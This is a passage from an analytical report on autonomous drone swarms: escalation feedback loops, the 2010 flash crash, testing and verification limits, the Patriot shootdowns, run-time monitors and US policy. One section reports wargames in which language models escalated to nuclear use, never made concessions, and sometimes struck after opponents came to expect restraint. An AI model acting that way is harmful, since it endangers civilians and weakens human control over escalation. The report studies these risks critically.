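| Feared harm | How interaction could cause it | How it could happen anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets | One drone's mistaken identification spreads to the others | A single drone makes a mistake |
| Friendly fire | Two friendly systems each treat the other's reaction as an attack | A crew or a sensor fails to recognise an ally |
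| Failed mission | Drones crowd onto the same targets, or all turn back together | Bad weather, jamming or a software bug |
| Escalation | Opposing systems keep answering each other's moves | Leaders misread each other |

The Russian drone strike near a Ukrainian petrol station in July 2026 shows why the last column is important. In *Faster, not wiser*, Moffett (2026) writes that the drone was one of a group, but attributes the three deaths to its own miscalculated flight path.

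Interaction can make drones more or less likely to attack the wrong target, depending on how they combine what they see. Suppose each of ten drones has a 5% chance of mistaking a bus for a military truck, independently of the others. If three drones must agree before any of them attacks, the chance of an attack on the bus is about 1%. If they all act as soon as one identifies a truck, the chance is 40%. Drones that run the same software would tend to make the same mistakes, so a vote would help less than this calculation suggests.

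Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that better target recognition would save civilians overall. NSCAI cites a study of the war in Afghanistan that found misidentified targets accounted for about half of the incidents in which US forces caused civilian casualties. If machines made far fewer of these mistakes, a swarm could occasionally produce an emergent error and still harm fewer civilians than soldiers do. But while the figure shows room for improvement, it provides no evidence that swarms would make fewer mistakes.

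Friendly fire is most plausible between systems built by separate teams, like the navy's drones and jammer. If an air-defence battery treats aircraft that suddenly spread out as an attack, and a friendly swarm spreads out whenever a radar locks onto it, then the battery's own radar can make the swarm spread out and the battery will fire on it.

Failed missions get less attention from campaigners because they may harm nobody, but they are probably the most common way for a swarm to go wrong. A failsafe can cause a mission to fail. If every drone returns to base when it loses its link, an enemy with a good jammer can send the whole swarm home. Commanders therefore have a strong reason to weaken failsafes, despite critics' calls for stronger ones.

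### How two opposing systems could escalate

Escalation is the most serious of the four harms. It is also the hardest to rule out by testing, because no military can run trials with its enemy's software. Escalation starts with a feedback loop, like the one between the two armed patrols that each advance when the other does. If a gust of wind carries one side's drone across the border between them, the other side sends drones to meet it, the first side responds to those, and so on.

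Whether the exchange grows depends on how strongly each side responds. Let *a* be the number of drones that side A sends, on average, for each one that B has just sent, and let *b* be the same number for B. After *n* rounds, in which each side has responded once per round:

size of the latest move = size of the first move × (a × b)ⁿ

If each side sends 1.2 drones for every one it sees, a × b is 1.44, and each round is 44% larger than the last. Starting from a single drone, two patrols of forty would have committed all their drones after about sixteen responses, or just over half a minute if each response takes two seconds. If people made each decision and took six hours over it, the same sixteen responses would take four days, giving the two sides time to call each other.

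One restrained side can stop the growth. If A sends 1.5 drones for every one it sees but B sends only 0.6, then a × b is 0.9 and the exchange fades. Against A, any ratio below two-thirds is enough. But B cannot reliably know A's ratio beforehand, and a commander who always answers with less than the enemy sends may lose the border.

The loop also ends once the patrols run out of drones. The fighting can become a war only if it spreads to something larger, such as missile batteries that fire automatically when a patrol disappears, or a government that decides to retaliate. Planners can therefore let a patrol react in seconds but require a person to decide before any other force joins in.

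Writers on deterrence call a conflict that escalates out of control in this way a "flash war". *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the speed of autonomous weapons as one of several possible routes to inadvertent escalation. Others include shifts in how states perceive the balance of power, and planners who rely on AI recommendations they cannot explain. These other routes would exist even if weapons never reacted to each other.

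### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The name "flash war" comes from a crash on the American stock market on 6 May 2010. That afternoon, the Dow Jones index fell to nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, below its previous close. It regained most of the sudden part of that loss within about twenty minutes.

The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint explanation that September. An investment firm had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one period of 14 seconds, these traders traded more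 than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

The selling program did what its users had asked, and as far as anyone knows, most of the others did too. The crash came from their reactions to one another, so it is a real and expensive example of emergent behaviour between competing systems. Its causes are still in some dispute. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he never meant to fill. An enemy could use decoys against a swarm in much the same way.

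The crash also ended in a way that a battle could not. An automatic circuit breaker at the Chicago exchange where the contracts traded paused trading in them for five seconds, after which the price steadied and began to recover. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, and regulators extended automatic pauses to individual shares. Opposing armies have no shared authority that can halt both sides or investigate afterwards, and deaths cannot be reversed. Markets also attract buyers when prices fall too far, but nobody profits in the same way from calming a battle.

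In other respects, the comparison overstates the danger. A trading program can buy and sell the same contract thousands of times, but a drone that explodes can't be used again. Drones also take minutes to cover a distance that a sell order crosses in milliseconds. A flash war fought by small drones would therefore be slower than the crash and would run out of drones. Cyber weapons and electronic jammers fit the comparison better, since they can act almost instantly and repeatedly.

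Several proposals would give armies a partial substitute for circuit breakers. NSCAI suggested "automated escalation tripwires", which would stop automated systems from escalating in certain situations until a person intervened. If only one side installs a tripwire, limiting its own response may still be enough to end the loop, but it leaves that side exposed if the attack is real. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the United States and the Soviet Union tried to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies. The new agreement would give states a forum for sharing information, which could help leaders recognise an accident but could not halt one within seconds.

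### RAND's wargame

RAND simulated this kind of crisis in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Human players managed a conflict involving both people and autonomous systems, and could choose how much autonomy to give their weapons. In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate.

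The players also used the autonomy settings to show resolve. Handing control to a machine signals to the enemy that an attack will bring a response even if nobody has the nerve to order one. A driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window makes a convincing threat in the same way, because the driver can no longer turn aside. In a crisis, leaders may therefore have a reason to remove the human delay that slows the feedback loop.

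The game is at best suggestive evidence about emergent behaviour. Its weapons were hypothetical, so how they reacted, and how quickly, reflected what people assumed about them. RAND calls the work exploratory and recommends wargames with more scenarios. Researchers have since used wargames to test remedies. Breaking Defense describes an exercise by Shugart, a retired submarine commander, and Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, in which experts played out a crisis in the South China Sea. Both the United States and China had large unmanned forces in the scenario, and the exercise examined measures that might build confidence between them.

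### Language models in simulated crises

In newer wargames, AI systems make the decisions. Juan-Pablo Rivera and co-authors ran an influential early one in 2024, in which copies of the same language model played all eight simulated nations. They tested five models, and every one showed some tendency to escalate, sometimes in ways that were hard to predict. Those models are now several generations old, and the scenarios were simple. Another 2024 study, by Max Lamparth and co-authors, compared language models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts and easily swayed by how the researchers framed the scenario, according to the summary in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026).

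Payne, of King's College London, had three later models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from about thirty options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

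Payne also built accidents into the game. Occasionally the game replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model that the change was accidental.

The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached four levels of escalation.

| Model | Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
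|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents caused it twice. GPT-5.2 had chosen an extensive nuclear campaign in one of those two games and a final nuclear warning in the other, and the game raised both choices to the maximum level. The accidents did so much damage because GPT-5.2 was already close to the top of the escalation ladder. Both games ended there, so they don't show how an opponent would have responded.

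The rest of the results contain better evidence for a feedback loop. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The most peaceful action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices.

Behaviour also changed with the circumstances. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its opponents had come to predict restraint, and Gemini twice did so just before GPT-5.2 launched a devastating strike. A tester who had seen only the games without a deadline would have badly underestimated the danger. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so their effect can't be completely separated from that of the scenarios' other details.

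These results come from simulated heads of government that reasoned at length before acting, so they offer little evidence about drones that react in seconds. Three models and 21 games are also a small sample, no people played the same games for comparison, and every game ended with a winner, which may have encouraged the models to fight for victory. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* praises the study's design and finds the study more carefully qualified than most headlines about it. The article considers it too sweeping to claim that the games prove AI would necessarily create dangerous new paths to escalation.

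The experiment is most relevant to AI that advises commanders. If both sides in a crisis relied on models like these, and each model recommended escalation in response to the other side's threats, the people who approved the decisions could repeat the two drone patrols' loop of escalation, though more slowly.

### What defenders reply

Defenders point out that people escalate too. A witness told a committee of the UK Parliament that accidental escalation "is already a great issue" between two humans. The witness also saw some benefit in using AI to understand how an opponent might perceive one's actions. A machine also feels no anger, so if its designers limit its response to 0.6 drones for every drone it detects, it will keep to that limit after a humiliating loss, when a human commander might exceed it.

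This is a good objection to anyone who compares machines with perfect people. But Payne's models had no anger either, and they still never made a concession. People have also sometimes refused to escalate when a computer's output suggested they should. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be false and did not pass it on. Keating nevertheless argues that keeping a person in the loop does not remove the dangers of AI weapons. A person with two seconds to decide could hardly do what Petrov did, because he had time to doubt the warning.

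Human control over nuclear weapons is a stronger reply to Klare's worst case. NSCAI recommended that the United States publicly confirm that only people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China. In November 2024, nine months after Klare's essay, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of that decision. Such a promise is hard to verify, and it does not prevent a leader from acting on bad AI-generated advice. But under the agreement, a runaway swarm's battle could become a nuclear war only if a person decided to use nuclear weapons, at least in those two countries.

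Defenders also argue that governments can tolerate losing a drone more easily than losing a crew. In June 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved retaliatory air strikes but called them off, saying that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might well have decided differently if a pilot had died.

On the other hand, losing a drone matters less than losing a crew, so commanders are more willing to risk drones and enemies are more tempted to shoot at them. RAND's wargame suggested that crewed forces may deter an enemy better for this reason. Suppose crewed patrols suffer two shootdowns in ten years, each with a 20% chance of starting a wider fight. If drone patrols suffer ten in the same period, each with a 4% chance, the expected number of wider fights is the same, at 0.4. Drones make the border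 safer only if the risk per incident falls by a larger factor than the number of incidents rises, and there have been too few cases to measure either.

The argument also applies only to the drones that a side loses. If a swarm sinks a patrol boat with thirty sailors on board, the sailors' government has as much reason to retaliate as if a pilot had sunk it.

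## Can anyone know beforehand what a swarm will do?

Testers can find many of a swarm's failures before combat and prove that it will never do certain things. They cannot try every situation it might meet, so some dangerous failures may appear only in combat.

Engineers call this work verification and validation. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need in real conditions. The two drones that compete for a target by radio could pass verification, because their software follows its rule exactly, but fail validation, because no commander wanted two drones over a hospital.

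### How many trials are enough?

The most direct test is to fly the swarm many times and count the failures. Suppose it flies 300 missions on a test range and never attacks anything it shouldn't. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean missions would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If a swarm has a 1% chance of failing in each trial, the chance that it gets through 300 independent trials without failing is just under 5%. After 300 trials with no failures, testers can therefore rule out a failure rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. As long as no trial fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

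| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at ten trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 month |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 820 years |

A single failure raises the first requirement from 300 trials to about 470. After a software update, the testers may have to start again unless they can show that it doesn't affect the behaviour they measured. A 1% failure rate is also high for a weapon. An army that flew a hundred swarm missions a day would have a failure every day on average. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, it would still have three or four a year.

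A trial here means a flight by the whole swarm. One flight by 300 drones does not count as 300 trials, because the drones influence one another. Likewise, Vaid's twelve networks of language-model agents amount to at most twelve independent trials, however many agents each contains. Even if all twelve had behaved perfectly, that result would have ruled out only a network failure rate above about 22%.

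The trials must also resemble the war. Suppose a swarm fails on 0.1% of missions in clear conditions and on 20% when the enemy jams its radios. If nobody jams the radios during testing, the swarm has a 74% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. If the enemy then jams half its missions, it will fail on about 10% of them overall, ten times the 1% rate the testers thought they had ruled out.

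Testers could correct for this if they knew how often each condition would occur. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which advises the Pentagon, expects the true mix of situations to be unknown for autonomous systems even without an adversary, and concludes that statistical sampling will not work. That conclusion is too strong if it means trials are worthless, because 300 clean flights are still good evidence about flights of the same kind, although the 1% limit does not carry over to different conditions.

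### Simulation

Computers make it practical to run large numbers of trials. If a simulated one-hour mission takes 36 seconds to run, a hundred computers can finish 30,000 missions in three hours. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), by a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, recommends running thousands of simulated cases and measuring the results statistically. Testers would then fly the real system at the limits of its operating conditions to check that it behaves as predicted. Israel Aerospace Industries had already used a simulator called Gazebo to gather such statistics.

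Yet 30,000 runs without a failure only put a limit on the failure rate of the simulated swarm, and the real one may differ. A simulator might leave out a ridge that blocks a signal, or the half-second in which a drone acts on old information. It can also allow things that could never happen in reality, like the box surfing in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game. Geopolitical Hub's *Black Box paradox* warns that military AI often behaves predictably in simulation and then produces unexpected results in the field, where enemies use deception and conditions change.

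Some of the gap comes from poorly maintained models. The Defense Science Board found that some Pentagon programmes built a model early on to compare designs and then failed to update it as the design changed. Testers who rely on such a model are studying an outdated design of the swarm.

### Model checking and the number of joint states

With model checking, engineers don't have to guess which cases to try. They write a simplified model of the swarm and a precise rule, for example that two drones never cross the hospital on the same mission. A program then works through every situation the model can reach, and either proves that the rule always holds or produces a sequence of events that breaks it. For the two drones, it would try both orders in which the claims can arrive and report the one that breaks the rule, even if that order came up only once in a million flights. Model checking could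 also have found the endless loop between Mathbot and FrescoBot on Wikipedia, but only if somebody had put both programs into one model.

This works well for a few drones, but the number of situations grows exponentially with the number of drones. Suppose each drone in a model can be in any of 25 squares on a map and any of four modes, such as searching or attacking, which gives it 100 possible states. Each additional drone multiplies the total by 100, so *n* drones have 100ⁿ joint states. The table assumes a computer that checks a billion states a second. In the last column, the drones are interchangeable, so the computer tracks only how many are in each state.

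| Drones | Joint states | Time to check them all | Time if the drones are interchangeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 million | A thousandth of a second | Less |
| 5 | 10 billion | 10 seconds | A tenth of a second |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 3,200 years | 12 hours |
| 20 | 10⁴⁰ | Far longer than the age of the universe | 780,000 years |

Treating the drones as interchangeable helps a lot with ten drones but hardly at all with twenty. Real drones have many more than 100 states, because their positions vary continuously and messages may be in transit between them.

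Statistical model checking is faster than proof but provides only an estimate. Engineers write the rule just as precisely, but a computer tests it on a random sample of simulated runs and estimates how often it fails. Herd, Luck and colleagues (2015) describe an approach of this kind in *Approximate verification of swarm-based systems*. They were interested in swarms for safety-critical work because a swarm can tolerate the loss of some members. The number of runs needed depends on how precise the estimate must be, not on the number of joint states, so the method can handle twenty drones or two hundred. But as with field trials, a limited number of runs can easily miss a rare failure.

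Both methods check a model of the swarm, so an error in the model can invalidate the result. Suppose a model checker proves that the drones never cross the hospital if they collect claims for half a second before dividing the targets. The proof assumes that every claim arrives within that time, so it no longer applies if jamming delays one by a full second.

Engineers can sometimes check a swarm without the work growing as drones are added. If a lock keeps each drone from attacking outside a fixed area, the swarm can't attack outside it either, so engineers need to check only one drone's lock, whether the swarm has ten members or a thousand. For a limit on the swarm's total, such as attacking at most three substations, they must first turn it into limits on individual drones.

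### An enemy looks for the untested case

An enemy can make a rare failure common. If a swarm fails in only one situation in a million, thirty thousand random simulations have a 3% chance of including that situation. But if an enemy discovers that a certain pattern of radar pulses triggers the failure, every mission within range of that enemy's radars may fail.

The Defense Science Board recognised this difficulty. Testers have to show that a swarm's emergent behaviour occurs when its operators want it and that nobody can provoke it in a harmful form. Random trials are a poor way to show this. It is better to have a team play the enemy and reward it for breaking the swarm, or to train an AI opponent to do so. *UC-PSRO* used a trained opponent to measure how easily its simulated swarms could be exploited. If the search finds a weakness, engineers can fix it. If it finds none, the swarm may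 be robust or the searchers may have lacked the enemy's ingenuity, and there is no equivalent of the 300-trial rule for telling which.

A commander also has a reason to want some unpredictability, because an enemy can exploit a machine's predictable habits without breaking into its software. Scharre (2016) calls this "behavioral hacking" in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. For example, an enemy that knows drones always approach from the direction of the sun can put all its guns on that side.

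A swarm can be unpredictable to the enemy without being dangerous to anybody else. Its planners could approve eight routes that all avoid a nearby hospital, and let the drones pick one at random. The commander would know that any route they took was acceptable, even without knowing which one it would be.

### What three studies concluded

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wrote in 2016 that emergent behaviour makes autonomous systems harder to test even when they don't learn, and that more research was needed to find the best tests for it. The board expected it to be difficult to predict whether a swarm of hundreds or thousands of simple machines would adapt in ways that helped or harmed a mission. It also called the Pentagon's testing methods inadequate for software that learns. It suggested developing better methods on supply-planning software first, because experts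 can easily judge whether a plan is good.

Despite this, the Board mainly recommended that the Pentagon adopt autonomous systems faster. It also wanted testing to continue throughout a system's life, use much more simulation, and include the enemy's likely countermeasures.

Ilachinski (2017), in *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, was more pessimistic. Pentagon policy already required testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior" and to show that weapons would work against adaptive enemies. Ilachinski found that existing practice provided for neither. Testers relied on closed, scripted trials, but an autonomous system has too many possible states to check and behaves differently in different surroundings. A shorter version, *Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy* (2017), lists the failure to appreciate this unpredictability as one of four gaps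 in the Pentagon's preparations.

Ilachinski goes further and calls AI "fundamentally unpredictable". The main example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. One of its moves surprised Lee so much that he left the room for fifteen minutes. But the move was legal, as all of AlphaGo's moves were, and the program won that game. Observers could still count on the program to obey the rules and play well, so the example supports only the narrower claim that people may be unable to foresee a machine's individual choices.

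*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes between whether a system performs as well as it did in testing and whether anyone can foresee what it will do in a particular operation. A reliable system can still be unpredictable in the second sense, because its operators send it into places they have not seen. Holland Michel treats predictability as a matter of degree and asks how much of it each use of a weapon requires, which is more helpful than asking whether swarms are predictable in general. A swarm that maps an empty minefield needs much less predictability than one that hunts vehicles in a town.

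### Normal accidents

Some scholars argue that better testing can never eliminate serious accidents in certain kinds of system. The sociologist Charles Perrow made the case in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow identified two conditions that together make accidents inevitable in the long run:

1. **Complex interactions.** Parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see.
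2. **Tight coupling.** One part's failure spreads to the next so quickly that nobody has time to intervene.

At Three Mile Island, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. The emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid its indicator light. Then a relief valve stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took thirteen seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and more than two hours to find the open one. Each fault was minor, and engineers could have prevented any of them if they had thought of it.

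Scharre applies the theory to autonomous weapons and adds a reason they could be worse than weapons under human control. People make different mistakes, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same one at once, but thousands of machines running the same software easily could.

UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) also predicts that such weapons will meet both of Perrow's conditions. It warns that spare parts and backups can cause accidents, because they add interactions and encourage people to take risks. This matters for swarms because their spare members are one of their main attractions. For example, the relay that kept drones from returning to base by passing on the "all well" signal was a backup in case the direct link failed.

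Proponents of a rival theory, high reliability theory, point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which have fewer accidents than one would expect from such dangerous work. UNIDIR doubts that the methods used there would transfer to autonomous weapons. Carrier crews watch the operation constantly and correct small errors, which nobody can do for a swarm that has lost contact. They also launch aircraft day after day, while a military might send a large armed swarm into battle only a few times.

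Perrow's more useful claim is that nobody can calculate a complex system's chance of failure beforehand, because the combination of failures that causes the accident is one nobody has considered. His claim that accidents are inevitable is less informative than it seems. Anything with a small but constant chance of failure will fail eventually, even a very simple machine, and no record of safe operation could refute the theory, since its supporters can always reply that not enough time has passed.

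It also suggests that engineers can make a swarm easier to predict by reducing the number of interactions or leaving more time between them. The drones that collect claims for half a second before dividing their targets are less tightly coupled and more predictable than those that act on the first message.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the best-documented military example of a normal accident, American Patriot air-defence systems shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003. The Patriot uses radar to find aircraft and missiles and can fire at them automatically. This account follows Scharre.

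On 24 March, a battery mistook a British Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars, and shot it down, killing the crew. The aircraft's identification signal should have prevented this, but the identification system did not work properly. The battery was also in a mode that required human approval to fire, but the operator trusted the computer's label and approved the shot.

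Afterwards, the army kept Patriots on standby so that they could not fire automatically. On 2 April, a battery reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. To prepare for an attack, the operator switched the system from standby to ready, but the battery was set to fire automatically, so it launched a missile at once. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed the pilot. Investigators never established why it homed in on that aircraft.

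Only part of this was interaction between systems. Electromagnetic interference probably caused the false missile in the second case, possibly because the army had arranged its radars unusually. Each radar might have worked properly on its own, so this part resembles the case of the navy's drones and jammer. The operator's mistake about the firing mode was an interaction between a person and a machine. The first shootdown was mostly a chain of separate failures: a wrong label, a faulty identification system and an operator who trusted the label. The machines did not adapt to one another's behaviour in either case, so the shootdowns are weak evidence about emergent behaviour in swarms.

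The Patriot shootdowns are much better evidence about testing. A Defense Science Board task force found that many training exercises had already revealed the identification system's poor performance. The army had not fixed the fault, so prediction alone would not have saved the Tornado's crew.

The shootdowns also show how much a failure rate depends on what you count. Patriots engaged eleven targets in the war, and two were friendly aircraft, an 18% share that army investigators called unacceptable. But sixty batteries were operating while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and the task force estimated that a Patriot could have seen a friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million such occasions, the failure rate was one in a million. Ruling out a rate that low would have taken about three million trials without a failure, and a series of 300 trials would almost certainly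 have revealed no problem.

### Unpredictable drones in a reliable swarm

The strongest reply to these concerns is that testers may need to judge the swarm as a whole rather than its individual drones. Writing for the Lieber Institute, Trusilo argues that a swarm can become more reliable as its individual drones become less predictable, which would make both sides of the debate right, one about the drones and the other about the swarm. One example is the Hunter 2-S, a swarming drone that the Emirati company Halcon advertises. It may be impossible to foresee how such a swarm will use each drone, but that flexibility can help it reach its objective, because the drones can work around losses and are harder for defenders to stop.

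A swarm's overall success can be predictable even when no one can predict which drones will get through. If a mission needs any ten of a swarm's twenty drones to reach a bridge, and each drone has an independent 70% chance of getting there, the mission succeeds about 98% of the time.

How a swarm reaches its objective may matter greatly to people nearby. Suppose a swarm destroys a bridge on 98 missions out of 100, but on 15 of those 98 a drone also hits a civilian vehicle. The swarm then succeeds without harming civilians only 83% of the time. A test that recorded only whether the bridge was destroyed would miss this. The flexibility that makes the swarm reliable could even cause the harm, if a drone that meets heavy fire on one road switches to another that is full of refugees.

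Drones that reliably reach their objective may therefore still carry out unacceptable strikes. Trusilo's argument works best where every choice open to the drones is acceptable, as with the eight approved routes, because then nobody needs to predict which one they will take. Where some choices are unacceptable, testers have to measure separately how often the drones make them, because the success rate does not measure this. Trusilo accepts part of this and wants militaries to state how much risk they will tolerate at each level.

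### Hard limits and run-time monitors

Engineers can limit the worst a swarm could do even when they cannot predict exactly what it will do. Scharre calls this worst case the swarm's damage potential, meaning the harm it could cause before a person can correct it. For a weapon, this depends on the size of the warhead, the number of shots, the range and the time in the air. Suppose forty drones carry one small warhead each, and locks prevent them from attacking outside a square five kilometres wide or more than ten minutes after launch. However the drones interact, there can be at most forty explosions, all within that area and time, and engineers can know this without simulating 10⁴⁰ states.

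How reassuring this is depends on what lies inside the square. On an empty stretch of sea, forty explosions in the wrong places might harm nobody, but in a town they could kill hundreds. Limiting the targets, such as allowing the drones to attack only radars, can reduce the danger, but it depends on the drones recognising radars correctly. Such recognition can fail, as it did when the Patriot system that shot down the Tornado misidentified the aircraft as a missile.

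A limit on where drones may attack depends on accurate estimates of their position. If a drone's estimated position may be wrong by 50 metres and its bomb may drift by 100, engineers can draw the boundary 150 metres further in. But an enemy who feeds the drones false satellite signals can shift their estimated position by kilometres. The limit would then allow an attack outside the permitted area, even if the software enforcing it worked as designed.

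A run-time monitor checks a machine's actions during the mission. The Defense Science Board describes a robot with an onboard simulator that tests each command before the robot carries it out. If the simulated outcome breaks a set of rules, the robot does not act. The Aegis naval air-defence system already had a second processor on which crews could try out new functions before switching them on.

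A monitor can be far simpler than the system it watches. A learned policy may have 1.6 million adjustable values, as in OpenAI's game, but a monitor that compares a target's position with a map might need only a few pages of code. Engineers can check that code thoroughly even if nobody understands the policy.

A whole group is harder to monitor than a single drone. A monitor on one drone can stop it from leaving the area, but cannot detect that five other drones are about to attack substations in the same city unless they transmit their plans. If only three attacks are allowed and those reports arrive late, each of the six monitors may approve an attack because it counts its own drone among the first three. Operators can avoid this by giving only three drones permission to attack before any are launched. Monitors are therefore more dependable for rules that one drone can check by itself than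 for the group effects that critics fear most.

Monitors can also record what happened. Porter, Bieber and colleagues, in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, recommend building data recording into autonomous systems so that testing can continue after they enter service. Every mission then adds evidence from real conditions. With a weapon, however, a failure may kill someone before testers can learn from it.

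### What US policy requires

The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The Congressional Research Service (2026) gives January 2023 as the date of the latest revision. Under that text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon must go through rigorous verification and validation and realistic tests. These have to provide "sufficient confidence" of three things:

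1. The weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures.
2. It completes its attacks within the time, area and other limits that its commander intends. If it cannot, it stops or asks an operator for further input.
3. It is robust enough to keep both the likelihood and the consequences of failure to a minimum.

The second requirement, for hard limits, is the easiest of the three to verify. The first is the hardest, because nobody can test against countermeasures that the enemy has not yet invented. The policy makes a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it does not attach a number to "sufficient confidence", so one programme might accept 300 clean trials while another requires 30,000.

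Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before they enter service. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or intended surroundings requires a new review. The armed forces must watch for changes that call for more tests. These rules are sensible for systems that evolve, and on paper they answer some of Ilachinski's criticisms.

The directive has gaps in its coverage of swarms. It does not apply to unarmed platforms, so a group of scouts like the Israeli quadcopters over Gaza could fall outside it, even if other forces fire at whatever the scouts report. It also exempts cyber capabilities, although these can interact faster than any drone.

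The directive's text may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year to keep pace with AI. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending. Yearly reviews could bring in better testing methods sooner, but they also make it easier to relax a requirement that slows a popular programme.

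Some members of Congress want to put parts of the directive into law, which would make them harder to drop. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, provisions in the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and to share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. Incident reports would be especially useful for swarms because they would begin to show how often groups of machines fail in conditions that test ranges don't reproduce.

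## Can people control a swarm that organises itself?

Testing cannot rule out every failure, so someone may have to steer or stop a swarm after launch. People can do this to some extent. They can decide what the swarm is for, where it may go and when it must stop, but they have much less control over how the drones carry out the task. Enemy jamming can also cut off any control that depends on a radio link.

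### Five ways to direct a swarm

No operator can fly a hundred drones individually, so the operator gives orders to the group and leaves the details to the drones. Merel Ekelhof and Giacomo Persi Paoli describe several ways to do this in a 2020 UNIDIR study, also called *Swarm robotics*, and Verbruggen adds others from the technical literature. The table compares five of these methods, and its last column assumes that jamming cuts the operator's link to the drones.

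| Method | What the person knows | When it takes effect | What happens under jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set goals and boundaries | The task and the limits, but not the routes | At launch, or once the drones receive a new goal | The drones keep the old goal and limits |
| Choose a tactic from a playbook | How the tactic went in tests | After the drones have rearranged themselves | The last tactic continues, even if it no longer suits the situation |
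| Tune the rules or parameters | The new settings, but often not their effect on the group | Gradually, as the drones react to one another | Some drones may have the new settings and others the old ones |
| Steer a few leaders | Where the leaders are | At once for the leaders, later for the rest | The leaders lose their guidance, and the others may still follow them |
| Abort | That the attack should stop | When the order reaches each drone | Only a preset timer or return rule can stop the drones |

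Only simple orders had worked in trials by 2020. An operator could send a swarm to an area to look for red objects and form a ring around them, but only after programmers had defined "red object" and "ring" in code. Swarms could not carry out an order such as "take that hill". Language models have since made it easier to turn ordinary words into instructions, but a program's criteria for taking a hill may still differ from what the commander meant.

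A simpler way to control a swarm is to limit where it can fly. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix drones, planners asked for a flight plan for each one. The drones choose their routes in flight, so the planners had to learn to approve "a box" of airspace instead. Once the drones have the box's limits, they need no radio link to stay within them, but people don't control what the drones do inside the box.

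Verbruggen expects operators to control most battlefield swarms by choosing from a playbook, or set of prepared tactics. The US Golden Horde programme tested such a playbook in December 2020, with software that started different behaviours depending on the surroundings. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists presents playbooks as a way to keep some human control, but the Golden Horde test involved only two weapons.

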